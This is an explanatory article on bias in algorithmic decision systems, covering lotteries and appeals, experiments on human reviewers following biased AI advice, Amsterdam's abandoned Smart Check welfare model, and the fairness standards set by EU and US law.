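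An employer could also draw lots among candidates whose scores are too close to separate, but this may not reduce the number of places a group loses to a biased test. Suppose a test takes one point off every score in group B, and the employer replaces a cut-off of 80 with a lottery that gives everyone between 75 and 85 a 50% chance. A group B candidate who deserved 80 now has a 50% chance of the job instead of none. But one who deserved 75 drops out of the lottery, and one who deserved 85 loses a guaranteed place. If scores are evenly spread, group B loses as many places as before.

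Lotteries help more when many employers share a system. With a strict cut-off, all five employers that use the test reject the candidate who deserved 80 and scored 79. If each employer draws its own lots, the chance that all five reject the candidate is about 3%. Using different models at successive stages also helps when their biases differ enough to partly cancel out.

Appeals can limit the damage from an error, provided they correct the record as well as the decision. If a court overturns a conviction but a risk tool's data still include it, the person's next score will be wrong. Appeals can also create a disparity between groups. If a system wrongly rejects 100 people in each of two groups, and 40 from one group successfully appeal but only 20 from the other, 60 errors remain in the first group and 80 in the second. An organisation that finds an error on appeal should therefore look for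 similar cases among people who did not complain.

### Do human reviewers catch biased advice?

Many organisations rely on a person to review what the software recommends. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested how well this works in an experiment with 528 online participants. For each job, participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates. Four of the five were qualified, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The researchers simulated the AI and controlled the racial bias in its recommendations. The table gives the results for high-status jobs.

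| Simulated advice | Advice favoured white candidates | Participants favoured white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias for white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Without AI advice, participants showed no racial preference, but they reproduced a moderate bias in the advice almost exactly and resisted an extreme one only slightly. Wilson and colleagues based the moderate bias in favour of white candidates on tests of real language models, so it is the more realistic case. Even people who rated the advice as poor followed it under some conditions. Taking an implicit bias test first seemed to increase selection of candidates who defied a stereotype by about 13%, but none of the individual comparisons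 was statistically significant. The participants were not professional recruiters, and they had little reason to reject the advice because the candidates were equally qualified.

Professional recruiters in Denmark did better. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies handled by Jobindex, the country's largest job portal, between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, an algorithm recommended 100 people from a database of CVs. Recruiters could look at this list before searching the database themselves, or skip it. The ratios below compare women's chance of selection with men's.

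| Who chose the candidates | Women's rate ÷ men's |
|---|---|
| The algorithm alone (its top recommendations) | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who looked at the list, then searched | 0.85 |
| – people they contacted from the list | 0.79 |
| – people they found by searching afterwards | 0.88 |

Where recruiters used the list, the ratio also rose at each stage, from 0.73 among the people they saw in search results to 0.78 among those whose profiles they opened and 0.85 among those they contacted. Kaya and Bogers conclude that recruiters and the algorithm together produce the fairest lists. But recruiters decided when to use the algorithm, so the vacancies where they used it may have differed from the others. The comparison also used every available CV and did not account for qualifications.

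Working conditions may explain much of the difference between the two studies. Wilson's participants saw signs of race and could choose only from the candidates they were shown. Jobindex hid names, photographs and gender, and its recruiters could search beyond the list. An employer that wants its reviewers to correct a biased system can copy both features.

Reviewers can also add bias. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, cites Stevenson and Doleac's finding that race predicted when judges departed from an algorithm's sentencing advice, with longer sentences for Black defendants. Other research in the review found that some judges outperformed the algorithm. Reviewers also don't reliably step in where they are most needed. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people were less likely to correct the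 least accurate recommendations.

Organisations can test their own reviewers by inserting known errors into the system's recommendations and counting how many the reviewers catch. Information about the system's fairness may also help reviewers make fairer decisions, as *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) concludes from an experiment on parole decisions.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

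Amsterdam tried many of these methods on one system. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to decide which welfare applications needed investigation. An investigator could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home, and more than half of investigations found nothing wrong. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, but not gender, nationality or age.

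Amsterdam's choice of norm mattered from the start. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the original model.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
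| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants according to the first three measures and against Dutch applicants according to the last. The city chose the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

The city tested the model on past applications, and investigators checked the flagged cases without consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Unusually, the city also tested its caseworkers. They had the opposite bias and more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

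Developers then reweighted the training data. Among cases that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to Western nationals and less to non-Western nationals, and they did the reverse for the other cases. This nearly equalised the chosen measure for the two groups. However, the reliability of flags became less equal between the two groups, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not examined, widened.

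In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the model, and the bias reversed. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others. It also led to more investigations, not fewer, and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation, although it had seemed 20% more accurate in earlier tests.

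The model probably failed in part because its threshold was too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports considers the threshold easy to fix but the reversed bias harder to explain. The weights may have overshot because they corrected for a bias in older data that no longer matched the people applying.

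Chance may also have contributed. Suppose the 1,600 applicants were 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men. A rate 22% higher would be 18.3%, and by the formula above, an auditor would need about 2,000 people of each sex to detect that gap reliably. The reversal appeared for several characteristics, which makes chance less likely, but the characteristics overlap, so they don't count as separate confirmations.

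In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted roughly another year to refine the model. The city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists the model as out of use but still describes its treatment of groups as more equal than the existing process, although the live results cast doubt on that claim. In a similar case, the register's entry *reexamining benefit recipients* records that a municipality stopped developing an improved model because it could not rule out that inputs such as language skills acted as proxies for origin.

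Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city, told reporters that the city had used every tool the responsible-AI field recommends on "fundamentally a bad idea". He had warned that reweighting by nationality might leave migrant women, or migrant women in certain districts, worse off without anyone noticing. In March 2022, the city's Participation Council, which represents benefit recipients, had called for an end to the experiment. It considered the model disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

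Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that stopping it meant returning to caseworkers whose own decisions were biased. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias the city had made no systematic attempt to correct.

One failed pilot can't show that a fair model is impossible, and the model's poor performance was reason enough to end the pilot. The testing did work, since the city discovered the reversed bias within months, whereas the Dutch tax office used its childcare model for more than six years. The same tests also exposed a bias among caseworkers, but by June 2025 the city had repeatedly postponed its promised report on that bias.

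## What standard should a biased system have to meet?

When Amsterdam gave up Smart Check, welfare applicants went back to caseworkers who were also biased. Whether that was the right choice depends on the standard a system should have to meet. That standard could be complete freedom from bias, less bias than the people who decide now, or reasonable effort by the system's makers to reduce bias. Some critics would first ask whether anyone should base the decision on a prediction at all.

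### No bias at all

No system or person is free of bias by every measure. The impossibility theorems apply to a judge's predictions as much as to a computer's. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) acknowledged in its 2022 guidance on AI bias that no AI system can achieve zero risk of bias.

A standard of zero bias also doesn't distinguish a bad system from a much better one. In an experiment, a new label cut the care algorithm's racial bias by 84%, but both versions fail a test that allows no bias. A regulator who applied that test to new products would block the improved version, and hospitals might keep using the original.

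Eliminating some specific faults is still a sensible goal. Australia could have eliminated Robodebt's averaging error by requiring evidence of what people earned in each fortnight.

### Better than the people who decide now

ITIF defends a lower standard, under which an AI system only has to be less biased than the available alternative. ITIF lists the weaknesses of human experts, such as relying on stereotypes and refusing to admit mistakes, but it doesn't compare any system with the people it would replace.

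Economists have measured some of those people's biases. In the experiment by Patrick Kline and colleagues, large US companies contacted about 25% of fictional applicants with distinctively white names and 23% of those with distinctively Black names. Sendhil Mullainathan worked on both an earlier résumé experiment and the study of the care algorithm, and he compared the two in a 2019 essay, *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*. Researchers spent months sending out invented résumés to expose the employers' bias, while a statistical analysis of the algorithm's records was enough to expose its bias. Nobody could then reprogram the hiring managers, but the algorithm's makers could change the label.

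In the best-known direct comparison, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and colleagues (2018) tested New York City judges' bail decisions against an algorithm's predictions. The comparison is difficult because nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so they used the fact that some judges release more people than others. As Narayanan recounts, one simulated policy cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, and another cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Both gains were possible while reducing racial disparities.

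Real judges may not use an algorithm as a simulation assumes. When Kentucky introduced a risk assessment, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants. Megan Stevenson found that this happened because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban ones, not because the tool was more racially biased than the judges. Within the same county, Black and white defendants saw similar increases in release.

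An algorithm can also outperform a judge who was already jailing too many people. Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. Respondents considered even short jail stays so harmful that the researchers concluded no existing risk tool can identify people dangerous enough to justify detention. Narayanan notes that other methods might give different results.

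A lower average error can hide a loss for one group, as in this invented case:

| Wrong decisions | Group A (80% of people) | Group B (20%) | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People decide | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Software decides | 10% | 24% | 12.8% |

The software beats the people overall but is worse for group B. A fair comparison has to cover each group separately.

The main objection to this standard is that one algorithm can repeat its error at a scale no person can. Bommasani and colleagues report that, as of May 2023, over 60% of the Fortune 100 used algorithms from a single hiring vendor, HireVue. Suppose 100,000 people from group B apply for jobs, and 2,000 of them lose an interview because of the biases of many separate recruiters. Suppose that with a single program, there would instead be a 90% chance that nobody lost an interview to bias and a 10% chance that 10,000 people did. The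 program's expected harm would be 1,000 lost interviews, half the recruiters' total, but its worst case would be five times that total.

Scale makes testing before release more important, and it means one repair can help everyone. But Mullainathan's argument shows only that algorithms are easier to fix, and someone still has to fix them. Robodebt's formula was easy to test and change, yet the scheme ran for more than four years.

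### What European law requires

European law mostly requires reasonable effort. The EU's AI Act of 2024 has detailed rules for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, lending, welfare and policing. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the text as amended in July 2026.

| Article | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 9 | Eliminate or reduce risks as far as technically feasible, control the others, and ensure that the remaining risk is acceptable |
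| 10 | Examine data for biases that could cause harm or unlawful discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and mitigate them |
| 14 | Enable human overseers to override the system and to stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much |
| 15 | If a system keeps learning in use, "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk of biased feedback loops |

None of these articles requires zero bias or specifies a fairness measure. Providers must test their systems against measures and thresholds defined in advance, so a provider could choose equal false positive rates and leave false negative rates unequal. Article 15's rule on feedback loops doesn't cover a risk score with a fixed formula that counts convictions the score helped bring about. Article 10 partly fills this gap by requiring providers to pay special attention to bias where a system's outputs influence its later inputs.

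The rules for uses such as hiring were due to apply from August 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law, postponed them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, will apply from 2 August 2028. If a system is on the market before the relevant date, companies can generally keep selling it without meeting the new requirements, unless they significantly change its design.

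The amendment also makes it easier to look for bias. EU data protection law restricts the use of information such as ethnic origin, which auditors need to compare groups. The AI Act originally made an exception only for providers of high-risk systems. The exception now also covers organisations that use those systems, and providers and users of other AI, though the provision does not require these newly covered organisations to look for bias. Organisations relying on the exception may use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic data, would not work, and they must delete it once they have corrected the bias. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), legislators kept a test of "strict necessity" that the European Commission had wanted to relax.

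### What American law requires

Under the US doctrine of disparate impact, an employer can break the law without intending to discriminate. If a test rejects far more people from one racial group, the employer must show that the test is job-related and necessary for the business. Even then, it can lose if it refused to adopt an equally useful alternative with less impact on that group.

Federal enforcement has weakened since April 2025, when President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact cases as low a priority as the law allows (Executive Order 14281). An executive order can't repeal a statute, so job applicants can still sue. Another order, from July 2025, requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. People have to agree on what neutrality means before they can apply that standard, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests of political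 bias show.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish a bias audit but sets no limit on how biased an audited tool may be. Many employers have posted no audit, but they are not necessarily breaking the law. It covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether their tools do.

Colorado went further with a 2024 act that would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it in April 2026, and the Justice Department moved to join the case two weeks later. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports that the department had never before intervened in a challenge to a state's AI regulation. A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April, according to Scace's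 *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026), and in May the state replaced the act with a scaled-back version.

The new law, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), drops the duty to prevent discrimination. Businesses will have to tell people when software materially influences decisions on matters such as jobs, loans and housing. If the result is unfavourable, they must explain the software's role within 30 days, let the person correct factual errors, and offer human review where this is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must consider the evidence and may not simply accept the software's output. Existing discrimination law still applies, and using an automated tool is no defence. The law starts on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

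These rights help with errors that one person can see. Someone wrongly accused of owing money could point to payslips. But a rejected applicant can't tell from one decision that the software rejects a whole group too often. The right to correct data also excludes scores and predictions, and the law's exemption for some fraud-prevention technology might cover a system like the Dutch childcare model.

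### Is correcting a group disparity itself discrimination?

In the xAI case, the Justice Department (2026) argued that Colorado's 2024 act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The act required companies to prevent unintended differences between groups, but exempted algorithms that discriminate to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. In its complaint, quoted in Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, the department argued that the act "compels discrimination" because companies could comply only by treating people differently according to traits such as race and sex. The court did not decide that question in its temporary order.

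The objection is strongest against separate thresholds. If a lender sets a cut-off of 620 for group A and 590 for group B, it refuses an applicant from A who scores 600 and accepts one from B with the same score. The refused applicant may have done nothing to cause the disadvantage the lender wants to offset. Since 1991, federal law has banned US employers from adjusting scores or using different cut-offs on employment tests because of race, sex, religion or national origin.

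Narayanan, who criticises bias correction for different reasons, agrees that it can't be neutral. Science can't determine how strong a correction should be. Narayanan recalls Solon Barocas warning in 2017 that many fairness projects might be affirmative action in disguise, and would meet resistance once people saw them that way.

However, a separate threshold for each group can correct a faulty measurement. If the credit score runs 30 points too low for group B, a score of 590 in group B means the same chance of repayment as 620 in group A. A single threshold would treat equally creditworthy people differently. Justifying separate thresholds this way requires evidence that the score is too low for group B, and unequal approval rates alone don't show that.

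Many other corrections don't treat individuals differently by group. For example, a hospital that predicts illness instead of cost applies one rule to everyone. Researchers needed data on race to find the problem, but the corrected system can choose patients without it.

The Justice Department also says that laws like Colorado's force AI models to produce "false results". Google's image generator shows that correcting for bias can have this effect. But if police arrest one group less often for the same offences, a score that matches the arrest records is misleading even before any correction.

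An employer who fears a disparate-impact lawsuit may quietly balance its numbers across groups, even though the law doesn't require this, because it is cheaper than proving that a test is valid. Regulators can reduce this temptation by asking employers to show that their tests are valid and to search for better measures, instead of looking only at outcomes.

### Changing the decision instead of the model

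Narayanan argues that even if ProPublica had found no racial gap in COMPAS, people would still disagree about whether a court may detain someone for a crime they might commit. He considers it effectively a category error to ask whether an algorithm by itself is fair, because fairness is a property of the whole system, including the officials who use the algorithm and the people it affects.

Vendors of hiring software advertise that their tools have passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of none that has let outsiders test whether its tool predicts job performance. When journalists digitally added a bookshelf to the background of a candidate's video, Retorio, a video analysis tool, gave the candidate a much higher score. A tool that scored everyone at random could pass an audit that checks for differences between groups. Employers also use such tools mostly for lower-paid jobs, such as retail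 and call-centre work, so the burden falls mostly on people applying for those jobs, and an audit that compares applicants for a single job can't detect that.

Some disparities raise political questions that researchers can't settle. In 2016, journalists found that Amazon's free same-day delivery reached white residents at more than twice the rate of Black residents. Amazon said it had chosen the delivery areas by cost and efficiency. Narayanan thinks the public has to decide how much a company should do to make up for a long history of segregation.

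In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2022), Ben Green reaches a similar conclusion from the impossibility theorems. The theorems force a choice between fairness measures if the decision and its consequences are fixed. Green argues for changing those instead, by reducing the inequality behind the different base rates or the harm that follows from a bad score.

Limiting the consequences of a biased score can reduce the harm it does. Chouldechova calculated that with penalties of one to three years, the gap in COMPAS's false positive rates would add about five months to the average sentence of Black defendants who would not reoffend. If penalties ranged only from 12 to 15 months, the same scores would add less than three weeks. If a court used the scores only to offer help, such as reminders of court dates, a false positive would do little harm.

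Money spent on prediction might also do more good elsewhere. Suppose a city has €1 million for grants of €1,000, and half of the eligible people are in serious need. If it chooses recipients by lottery, its 1,000 grants will reach 500 people in serious need. If it spends €200,000 on a model that raises their share of the grants to 60%, the remaining 800 grants will reach only 480. If the model raised their share to 70%, the grants would reach 560, and the model would be worth buying. Narayanan cites research by Juan Carlos Perdomo showing that, under certain conditions, expanding access does more good than improving prediction.

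The main reply to Narayanan and Green is that institutions change slowly, and people need protection in the meantime. A hospital can change a label long before society removes the reasons Black patients receive less care. Narayanan concedes that it is hard to test whether small improvements delay deeper reforms, and credits public pressure and legal action with some successes. Amazon, for example, scrapped a biased recruiting tool, and British police changed a risk tool that critics said flagged too many people from poorer areas. Narayanan and two coauthors also regard gaps in error rates as useful warning signs, but not as targets.

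Rejecting a model leaves the decision to someone else, who may be more biased. The case against using a model is therefore strongest when the model doesn't work or the decision itself is unjustified. If bias is the only problem, critics have to show that the alternative is better.

### When "impossible" becomes an excuse

Nobody can eliminate all bias, but a company can use that fact as an excuse not to fix a bias it could remove. The maker of the care algorithm could have said that every algorithm is biased, but that would not have justified keeping the old label. A company that calls a bias unavoidable should have to say which disparity it means, what it has tried, and what it would give up by reducing that disparity further.

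Requiring the complete removal of bias can also harm people. If the bail simulations are right, banning every imperfect algorithm could keep up to 42 of every 100 jailed defendants in jail without reducing crime.

How cautious to be depends partly on what happens to people when a system is wrong. The AI Act requires the European Commission, when deciding whether to add a use to the high-risk list, to consider whether people can opt out, how much power whoever uses the system has over them, and how easily someone can reverse the result. By these criteria, a music service can release an imperfect recommender and improve it later, but a benefits office should have to show that its system works before using it, because claimants can't go elsewhere and a wrong decision can leave a family in debt for years.

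Amsterdam was right to stop Smart Check, which did no better than the city's caseworkers. But the city should also finish its study of those caseworkers, because their errors affect the same applicants.
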